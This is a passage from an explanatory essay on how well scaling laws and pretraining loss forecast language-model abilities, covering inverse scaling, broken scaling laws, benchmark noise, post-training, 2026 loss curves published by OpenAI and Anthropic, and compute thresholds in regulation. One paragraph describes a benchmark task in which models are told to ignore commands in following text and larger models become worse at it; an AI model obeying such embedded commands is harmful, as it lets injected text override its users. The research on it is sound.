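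| Training data | Three general datasets | One main mixture, a quarter of it code and mathematics |
| Scores near chance | Kept | Left out of the fit |
| Curve | Exponential in loss | S-shaped in compute |
| Test | Fit to all the models | Prediction of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute |

The choice of tasks and the treatment of scores near chance probably matter most. Krajewski and colleagues used benchmarks on which their models made clear progress, which would have excluded many of the tasks that failed Lourie and colleagues' criterion. Their largest run used about five times as much compute as Gadre and colleagues' largest, and they trained on enough code and mathematics for scores on those subjects to rise. The S-shaped formula could also fit some breakthrough tasks that an exponential curve can't.

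The results are compatible because scores on a well-chosen benchmark can be predictable over a short distance under a fixed recipe, even if most tasks in a large collection are not. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes downstream predictions as noisier than predictions of loss but often reliable "under controlled regimes". Neither team applied Apple's formula and cutoff to all 46 tasks, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks.

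### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Extrapolation fails most clearly when the trend reverses. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced Hindsight Neglect. The organisers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with roughly $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Some of the models were private, so entrants couldn't tailor their questions to them. The organisers also paid people to check the answers to the winning tasks, because a true-or-false quiz with a reversed answer key would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

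Eleven of the 99 entries won a prize, all of them third prizes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

| Suspected cause | A winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates faulty reasoning in its training text | Conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Round to two significant figures, when the wrong option has two decimal places |
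| The solved examples mislead | Solve an equation after nine examples with the same answer as it and a last one with a different answer |

Better text prediction can directly make a model worse at copying text exactly. Most writers spell "priors" correctly, so a model that has learned this well is more likely to correct "prios" even when a user asks for an exact copy.

Inverse scaling doesn't always last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest took about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again as the models grew. On four they kept falling, and on one they rose throughout. A forecaster who extended the downward trends to only about five times the compute would have predicted the wrong direction on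 more than half of the tasks.

Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, that medium-sized models get the answers wrong because they do the easier task, and that large models can tell the two apart. Large models often recovered only part of the lost performance, though, and on several tasks the largest model still scored no better than the smallest. Adding a single solved example to the prompt turned all four of the remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped.

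Performance can also improve with scale before it declines. One winning task instructs the model to ignore any commands in the text that follows. As models grew, they first got better at this and then got worse. A safety team that tested only the smaller models would have seen the weakness shrinking. More recently, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer.

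The 11 winners out of 99 entries can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because entrants deliberately looked for tasks that showed it and the judges also considered whether a task was important.

### Breaks beyond the fitted range

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the flexible formula that Krajewski and colleagues tried alongside their own. It joins several power laws into one smooth curve, which can change direction or speed. With a single break it is

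$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-cf}$$

Here $y$ measures error and $x$ measures scale, such as compute or the amount of training data. When $x$ is well below $d$, the bracket is close to 1 and the error follows an ordinary power law with exponent $c_0$, which changes to $c_0 + c$ when $x$ is well above $d$. Smaller values of $f$ make this break sharper.

We can use the formula to see why a break is so hard to detect in advance. Suppose that $a = 0$, $c = 2$ and $f = 0.1$:

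| Scale, relative to the break | Error, relative to a power law with no break |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 100.00% |
| One half | 99.98% |
| At the break | 87% |
| Twice | 25% |
| Ten times | 1% |

A researcher working at half the scale of the break would have to measure the error to within 0.02% to notice any sign of it. The ordinary power law predicts an error four times too high at twice the scale of the break.

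Caballero and colleagues tested this limit on a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each point. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but they could forecast the rest of the curve only if their fit included runs with at least 720. Noise explained only part of this, because they still needed points up to about 415 when they used noiseless data generated from the fitted formula.

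The formula in "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 75% of 20 language tasks. But in most of the paper's tests, the runs used for the fit already covered the region around a break. The paper concludes that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run. A forecaster can add more breaks to the formula, but the small runs contain no information about where to put them.

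### Whether small runs pick the right dataset

Developers often need to know only which of two options will be better, not by how much. DataDecide tests such predictions for training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. They ran each combination from three random starting points but stopped most of the repeats early. They then ranked the datasets by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how well smaller models predicted this ranking.

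Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which of two datasets would train the better large model. Comparing models with 150 million parameters, which take roughly 2% of the compute of the larger models, gave the right answer about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes did no better for the same compute. This is a little surprising, because only a scaling law can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers found it difficult to separate real crossings from noise.

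Random variation between training runs is large enough to cause many of the mistakes in ranking datasets. For some datasets, the accuracy of identically trained 1-billion-parameter models could vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. If two datasets truly differ by 2 points and the standard deviation for each is also 2 points, comparing one run from each ranks them correctly only about 76% of the time.

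Predictability varied greatly between benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, tiny models could predict the ranking of datasets with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, predictions beat guessing only when they used partly trained copies of the largest models. On two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, small models scored too low for their accuracy to be useful, but the probability they gave to correct solutions predicted which dataset would give better final accuracy about 80% of the time. Using this probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

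An 80% success rate is useful for choosing data, since most mistakes probably involve nearly equal datasets. It is weak evidence about whether anyone can forecast a score. All the models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter and had at most 1 billion parameters, so the dataset rankings may change in much larger models.

### Which benchmarks can support a forecast

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for benchmark properties that predict whether small runs will be informative. They define noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by its average score. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similarly sized models, divided by the group's average score. When the ratio of signal to noise is high, the differences between models are large compared with the fluctuations in each model's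 score.

This ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often results from small models identified the right dataset. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this. For forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, noise in that model's own results had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast error. Noise therefore accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks, leaving more than half to other causes, such as a curve of the wrong shape.

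Noise in benchmark scores also limits how much one accurate forecast can prove. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points. A forecast that comes within half a point of such a model's final score is partly lucky, because stopping training slightly earlier would have given a different score.

Adding questions to a test does not always improve forecasts. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test, and researchers could choose datasets more accurately from small models' results on those 16 alone. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

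Heineman and colleagues also replaced scores with the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte. This usually made forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model more accurate:

| Benchmark | Forecast error for the score | Forecast error for the loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Jeopardy, quiz questions | 3.5% | 18.6% |

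The errors shrank on 73% of the 30 benchmarks. But the two columns show forecasts of different quantities, and a developer who knows MBPP's future loss to within 1% still has to convert it into a pass rate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) similarly objects that work predicting smoother losses leaves open whether those losses follow the performance people care about.

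Averages are not always easier to forecast than single tasks. Gadre and colleagues found single tasks much harder to forecast than an average, but Heineman and colleagues got smaller errors on some single benchmarks, including Jeopardy and TriviaQA, than on averages over many. Jeopardy and TriviaQA both require short written answers, so a model gains little from guessing.

### Which forecasts reach publication

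Published forecasts make task ability look more predictable than it is, because researchers tend to make them where they expect success. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and used only problems that its small models could sometimes solve. Magnusson and colleagues chose benchmarks that suited the size of their models. *Prescriptive Scaling* describes earlier work that sorts tasks into clusters to isolate the predictable ones.

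These choices can be legitimate. Gadre and colleagues selected their 17 tasks using only small models, so a developer could apply the same filter before training a large one. But the resulting forecast accuracy applies only to tasks that small models can already do, which are seldom the tasks that worry a safety team.

Choices made after seeing the results are more of a problem. Krajewski and colleagues did test extrapolation by keeping their largest runs out of the fit. But they chose the form of their law partly because they had seen a nearly straight line in early exploration, and they dropped scores within five points of chance after noticing that these disturbed the fit. Both decisions are reasonable, though they make the reported errors a little smaller than a forecaster should expect on a new benchmark.

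Failed forecasts may also go unpublished. In a hypothetical case where 39% of forecasts succeed, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in five, about 76% of published forecasts would be successes. Nobody knows the real proportions, because there is no public register of attempts.

To measure how often forecasts hold, developers would have to choose the tasks, formula and exclusions before a large run and then publish every result. The closest public example is OpenAI's set of HumanEval predictions for GPT-4, which covered six groups of problems and had one acknowledged miss.

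## From the pretrained model to the finished system

Most of the forecasts described so far predict a base model's scores. Post-training and tools can change those scores a great deal, but they don't change the pretraining loss, which developers measure beforehand.

### How scores rise while the loss stays the same

Instruction tuning mostly changes what a model does with a request. A base model that receives an exam question may continue with a second question, because exam papers list one question after another. Suppose it attempts an answer only a tenth of the time and gets 60% of those attempts right, for a pass rate of 6%. If training on questions with good answers, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), makes it attempt every question, its pass rate rises to 60%, even if it has learned nothing new about the subject.

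Reinforcement learning makes right answers themselves more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the answers that beat the group's average. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out when this gives the model anything to learn from. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of the rewards in a group of $g$ answers averages

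$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. For groups of eight answers, the formula gives:

| Chance of solving the problem | Variance of the rewards | Groups in which all eight rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 99.2% |
| 1% | 0.009 | 92.3% |
| 10% | 0.079 | 43.0% |
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
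| 99% | 0.009 | 92.3% |

This is one reason pretraining still matters to the finished system. Two base models with pass rates of 0.1% and 1% would both score close to zero on an ordinary benchmark. But the second would produce nearly ten times as many groups of attempts that contain both a success and a failure, so reinforcement learning would get a useful training signal much more often.

A model can also do better by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem directly, but can split the problem into five steps and get each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of a correct answer is then $0.95^5$, or 77%. Tools help in a similar way, because a model that can run its own programs doesn't have to predict their output and can try again when a test fails.

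Developers introduced several of these changes at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single scale, began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes from those months: more computation when the model is used, more reinforcement learning, and the reasoning text itself.

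Progress did not speed up on one of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, which came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the gains from post-training may be narrower than those from better text prediction, and a forecaster would need to know what a developer plans to train for.

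### Whether a better base model makes a better product

Differences between base models often do survive post-training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tests this for coding agents, which are models that work through a software task over many steps. Its benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real problems from software projects. The researchers fine-tuned three base models in exactly the same way and tested them with the same harness. They also measured the loss of the base models on the decisive actions in recordings of agents at work. These are the results for two models from Nvidia's Nemotron family:

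| Base model | Loss on decisive actions (bits per byte) | Score after identical fine-tuning | Publicly reported score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% |

The model with the lower loss scored higher both times. Loss predicted this order partly because the researchers measured it on text that resembles the task, as Huang and colleagues had done with code and mathematics papers. But each row also contains two scores for a single base model. Nano's two scores differ by more than ten points because post-training and testing differed, and no measurement of the base model could have predicted which score a developer would get. Three models are too few to estimate how strong the relation between loss and score is, and the relation was weaker for some measures when the researchers used other recordings.

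Longer pretraining can make the finished model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to changes of any kind as pretraining continues, so that the same amount of fine-tuning disturbs more of what the model has already learned.

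Even at the earlier point, that model had been trained on roughly 2,300 tokens per parameter, more than a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, so the result may not apply to large models trained on fewer tokens per parameter. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a milder version of the same effect. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on a set of conversations. Loss on similar conversations kept falling with longer pretraining, but loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. Judges preferred the chat models built from late checkpoints about as often as the one built from the final checkpoint. Longer pretraining also made a model's behaviour depend more on which conversations it was fine-tuned on.

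The last text used in pretraining can also affect how a model responds to later training, in ways that tests after fine-tuning may not reveal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly trained model into six branches and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what the model had already been trained on. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way. The branches scored within about one point of each other on tests of instruction following, refusal and general capability. But their results differed greatly after a further round of identical training, whether it used preferences between pairs of answers or automatically checked rewards.

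Scores partway through post-training can also be misleading. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for different lengths of time, up to nearly six passes over the data, and then trained each version with reinforcement learning. Longer fine-tuning led to worse final results, with the best share of problems solved within ten attempts falling from 0.806 to 0.481. Versions that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it. Too much fine-tuning had concentrated the model's probability on very few answers, so its attempts at a problem hardly varied and the rewards carried little information. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that high scores after fine-tuning can be misleading. *The Magic Correlations* compares model rankings before and after fine-tuning and finds that their reliability varies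 widely.

A developer can still forecast the scores of finished models if every model in the series goes through the same post-training. Predicting loss likewise depends on training the models in a consistent way, but post-training is harder to keep fixed because developers change it with nearly every release.

### Two developers' loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders could study the relation between pretraining loss and the finished system's ability only in open models, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*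 (Kaplan, 2026). Both articles discuss whether developers should use loss to limit the pace of AI development.

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, gives the figures from both companies' charts, together with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. For OpenAI's models they include:

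| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Their losses are so close to GPT-4o's that all three may share a base model, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that kind of training, predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

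Across the first four models in the table, the correlation between loss and AECI is only about 0.08. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra makes it −0.88, because that model has a much lower loss and a much higher score than the others. The same data can therefore support both the view that loss tracks ability over several years and the view that it is a poor guide to differences between models released close together.

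Anthropic's figures follow a similar pattern:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
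| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models span 10.5 points at the same loss. Among the 2026 models, lower loss nearly always goes with a higher score, though the August internal model scores slightly below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. This pattern over a few months doesn't prove that the falling loss caused the gains, because Anthropic could also have improved its post-training from one model to the next.

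### The case for watching loss

Loss has advantages over benchmark scores. Models eventually answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, and their scores then no longer show which model is better. Loss keeps falling as models improve, and Lorica notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a large fall could be an early warning that a new model may have abilities nobody has written a test for.

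Pachocki argues that training a better predictor of text is the main source of progress. In his view, the many other techniques in modern AI mostly use the intelligence that this simple process produces. Kaplan is more cautious, but he calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also found that as loss falls, its models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. One would expect this ability to depend on the base model, because the model can't make up for weak predictions by working through the problem in writing.

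The largest recent gains fit Pachocki's argument. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss than o3 and scores 27 points higher. Anthropic's November internal model has a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's and scores 6.9 points higher. Raschka is fascinated by how well the loss of the base models still matches people's impressions of the finished ones, but he would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better data and methods.

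An estimate from open models suggests that lower loss accounts for about half of recent progress. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula of this form:

$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + 6.9\,t$$

$L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the finished model's release date in years. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It predicts that if two models have the same base loss, one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so 52% of the yearly gain (plausible range 35% to 75%) came without any fall in loss.

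The date in the formula stands for everything other than loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It could also include pretraining data from which models learn more useful things at the same loss. Ivanov also doubts that the result will carry over to the leading companies' private models. Still, his formula reconciles the two patterns in the companies' figures, because loss can strongly predict ability among models of the same age while newer models do better at the same loss.

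According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027, similar to the recent advances in other fields. Such a forecast needs a link between a level of loss and a particular ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, wrote in reply to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the loss axis (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

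Yudkowsky's objection is fair when applied to new abilities. After a model shows an ability, a researcher can mark it next to the model's loss on a chart, but that label only records what happened. To test whether loss predicts abilities, someone would have to name an ability and a range of losses before any model reached that range, and state what post-training they assumed. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4 don't test this, because they were based on compute rather than loss.

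### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's losses fell slowly for three years and then quickly. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It fits two connected straight lines to the published losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the latest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

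The ratio is uncertain because OpenAI published losses for only 13 models, and the same data also determined where the two lines met. 机器之心 reports that METR's range is roughly 4 to 10 times.

The same article reports METR's finding that ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much. The AECI figures are consistent with this. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.002 while its score rose by 22 points, or about 24 points a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by about 17 points a year. OpenAI's scores rose faster when the loss barely changed, though both rates are rough because they rest on only three models.

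We shouldn't expect the two measures to speed up by the same factor. A benchmark index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain near the top of the scale need not represent the same improvement as one near the bottom. Equal falls in loss aren't equivalent either, because the reducible part of the loss shrinks as models improve. But we can still compare the timing of the changes. ECI growth nearly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, so something other than falling loss must have caused that change at OpenAI.

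The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that large-scale reinforcement learning caused the 2024 acceleration in ECI scores. He separates the trend by company and finds that the acceleration happened at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, whose scores sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Other observers have credited the later acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but such agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the earlier one.

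There is also a mundane explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research all at once. The steep section begins at about the time of a model known internally as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. gw considers the delayed scale-up the default explanation and criticises METR for not including it.

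If gw is right, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. At METR's rates, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.07 in the slow period and 0.12 in the fast one, the nine months after February 2026. The average over the four years is about 0.047 a year, twice the slow period's rate but less than a third of the fast period's. Some of the recent fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, and OpenAI then released models with higher losses. The gap between o3's loss and GPT-4.5's is nearly a fifth of the gap between o3's and GPT-6.2 Astra's.

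Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. From Claude 1 in March 2023 (a loss of 0.313) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From then to the internal model of November 2026, it fell by about 0.031 a year, 1.7 times as fast. If a general advance in pretraining had caused OpenAI's sevenfold change, we might expect a larger change at Anthropic. The ratio of 1.7 is probably a little too high, because the earlier models' dates include a delay before release and the last model, which is unreleased, has no such delay.

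### Doubts about OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Random error is unlikely to explain the steep fall. If the sample held 100,000 independent tokens and the per-token loss had a standard deviation of 2, the average would have a standard error of about 0.006. The error in the difference between two models would usually be smaller, because a hard passage raises the loss of both. Errors of that size leave doubt about whether o3 has a lower loss than o1, but not about whether GPT-6.2 Astra does.

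A sample of one company's code may also be unrepresentative. Ord objects that recent models train on more code than older ones did. Their loss on code could then fall faster than their loss on other text, and the curve would exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov tested something similar on open models by measuring loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to his results. But the share of code in training data may have changed less across his models than across OpenAI's, since his models span only 18 months.

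Mowshowitz also notes that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched from a list of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. A longer list contains longer tokens, so the same text has fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.877 per old token. The difference of 0.027 is more than a year's progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it could not cause the steep fall two years later.

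### Why losses from different developers are not comparable

Losses published by different companies can't be compared directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a published loss of 0.279, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761. On a shared scale, the lower loss would mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts text far better, but its AECI score is 46 points lower.

Tokenizers alone can reverse a ranking. Taylor and McCoy measured the perplexity of open models on a sample of Wikipedia text and converted the results to a common tokenizer, the one for Llama 3. The total loss on a text doesn't depend on how many tokens it is divided by. If a model's own tokenizer splits the text into $n$ tokens and the common one splits it into $m$, the adjusted perplexity is

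$$\text{PPL}_{\text{adjusted}} = \text{PPL}^{\,n/m}$$

Llama 3's tokenizer produces 288,768 tokens from this text. Two of the other models change places after the adjustment:

| Model | Tokens in the text | Perplexity with its own tokenizer | Adjusted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.104 | 4.989 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.740 | 4.899 |

Mixtral's raw perplexity is lower than Gemma's only because its tokenizer cuts the text into smaller pieces.

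Loss depends even more on the test text. Code is full of brackets, indentation and repeated names, so a model can have a much lower loss on code than on prose, and its loss can also differ considerably between two collections of code. OpenAI's sample is private, so other companies can't test their models on it. Publishing the sample would let them, but models could then be trained on it.

Even if everyone measured loss on the same text with the same tokenizer, differences in training data would still shift the relation between loss and task performance, as in the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using each year's best-known methods. They decided that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used the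 average score on ten benchmarks instead. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same is true at larger scales, developers have made the most progress in training data, which is also what makes comparisons by loss unfair.

Some technical choices also affect loss without affecting the finished product. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples are how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, whether it adds other objectives to next-token prediction, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. Ivanov's extreme case is a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could otherwise be very capable.

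For these reasons, Mowshowitz thinks it is most useful at first to compare successive models from the same company. Comparing companies would require each to run its base models on the same recent text and report the loss per byte. Ivanov could do this for open models because anyone can download them. His losses agreed less well between single datasets than between mixtures of three, so a shared test would also need text from several sources.

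## Compute and loss as stand-ins for capability in regulation

Regulators often have to decide which AI models to watch before anyone can test them. Pretraining loss is hard to use for this, because companies measure it on different text and mostly keep it secret. Training compute is easier to compare, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. Laws such as California's SB 53 therefore single out models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

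### The premises behind a compute threshold

Scaling laws seem to justify such a threshold, but the argument needs five premises:

1. Models trained with more compute have lower pretraining loss. This is the step from compute to loss.
2. Models with lower pretraining loss also have lower loss on dangerous tasks, such as finding a way into a secure network. This is the step from pretraining loss to task loss.
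3. Models with lower task loss succeed at those tasks more often. This is the step from task loss to score.
4. Better base models become more capable products. This is the step from base model to finished system.
5. A given amount of compute buys about the same ability for every developer, and will continue to do so while the threshold is in force. This requires all four steps to work the same way everywhere and to stay that way.

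The fifth premise holds in scaling-law studies because researchers deliberately use the same data, architecture and training method in every run. A regulation, however, has to cover companies that make different choices about all three and change them every few months.

A regulator can use a compute threshold as a filter, to decide which models to examine more closely, or as a forecast, to conclude that a model has a particular ability. A filter needs only a rough ranking. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, that 10 of them could seriously help an attacker, and that 9 of those 10 are among the 50 trained with the most compute. Examining those 50 would find 90% of the dangerous models with 5% of the testing needed to examine all 1,000, but assuming that all 50 are dangerous would be wrong for 41 of them.

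Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to a simple curve on only 39% of tasks, but a filter still works if abilities appear at unpredictable points, as long as they mostly appear in the larger models.

### Surprising abilities as an argument for both sides

Ganguli and colleagues' picture of large models, with predictable loss and surprising abilities, can support either side of the debate over thresholds.

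Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is the most suitable first filter available. On this view, surprising abilities are a reason to examine large models closely, and the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker opposed compute thresholds the same year, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, it is hard to justify a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP or any other value.

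A supporter of filters can reply that the threshold doesn't have to be exact. Examining a harmless model takes some time and money, while missing a dangerous one could be much worse, so a regulator can set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but Hooker's objection is stronger for models below it, which nobody examines. A regulator who leaves those models alone is predicting that every developer's smaller models are unlikely to be dangerous.

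### Compute and scores across developers

Public leaderboards provide some evidence about how well compute tracks ability when recipes differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* draws on about 7,000 models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, most of them open models that many different teams had post-trained. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers estimated an upper line, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They used an S-shaped curve:

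$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{H}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta \log_{10} C)}}$$

Here $C$ is the pretraining compute of the base model, $y_0$ is the score at very low compute, and $H$ is the total rise. An upper line is more useful to a regulator than an average because it estimates what a skilled team could get from a base model.

To find out whether the lines stay put, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last three of them calendar quarters ending in March 2025. They fitted each line to one period and tested it on the next:

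| Benchmark | Upper line at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Did the line hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 82.8% | Less well in the earliest test |
| BBH, hard tasks from BIG-bench | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR, reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
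| GPQA, advanced science questions | 42.4% | Yes |

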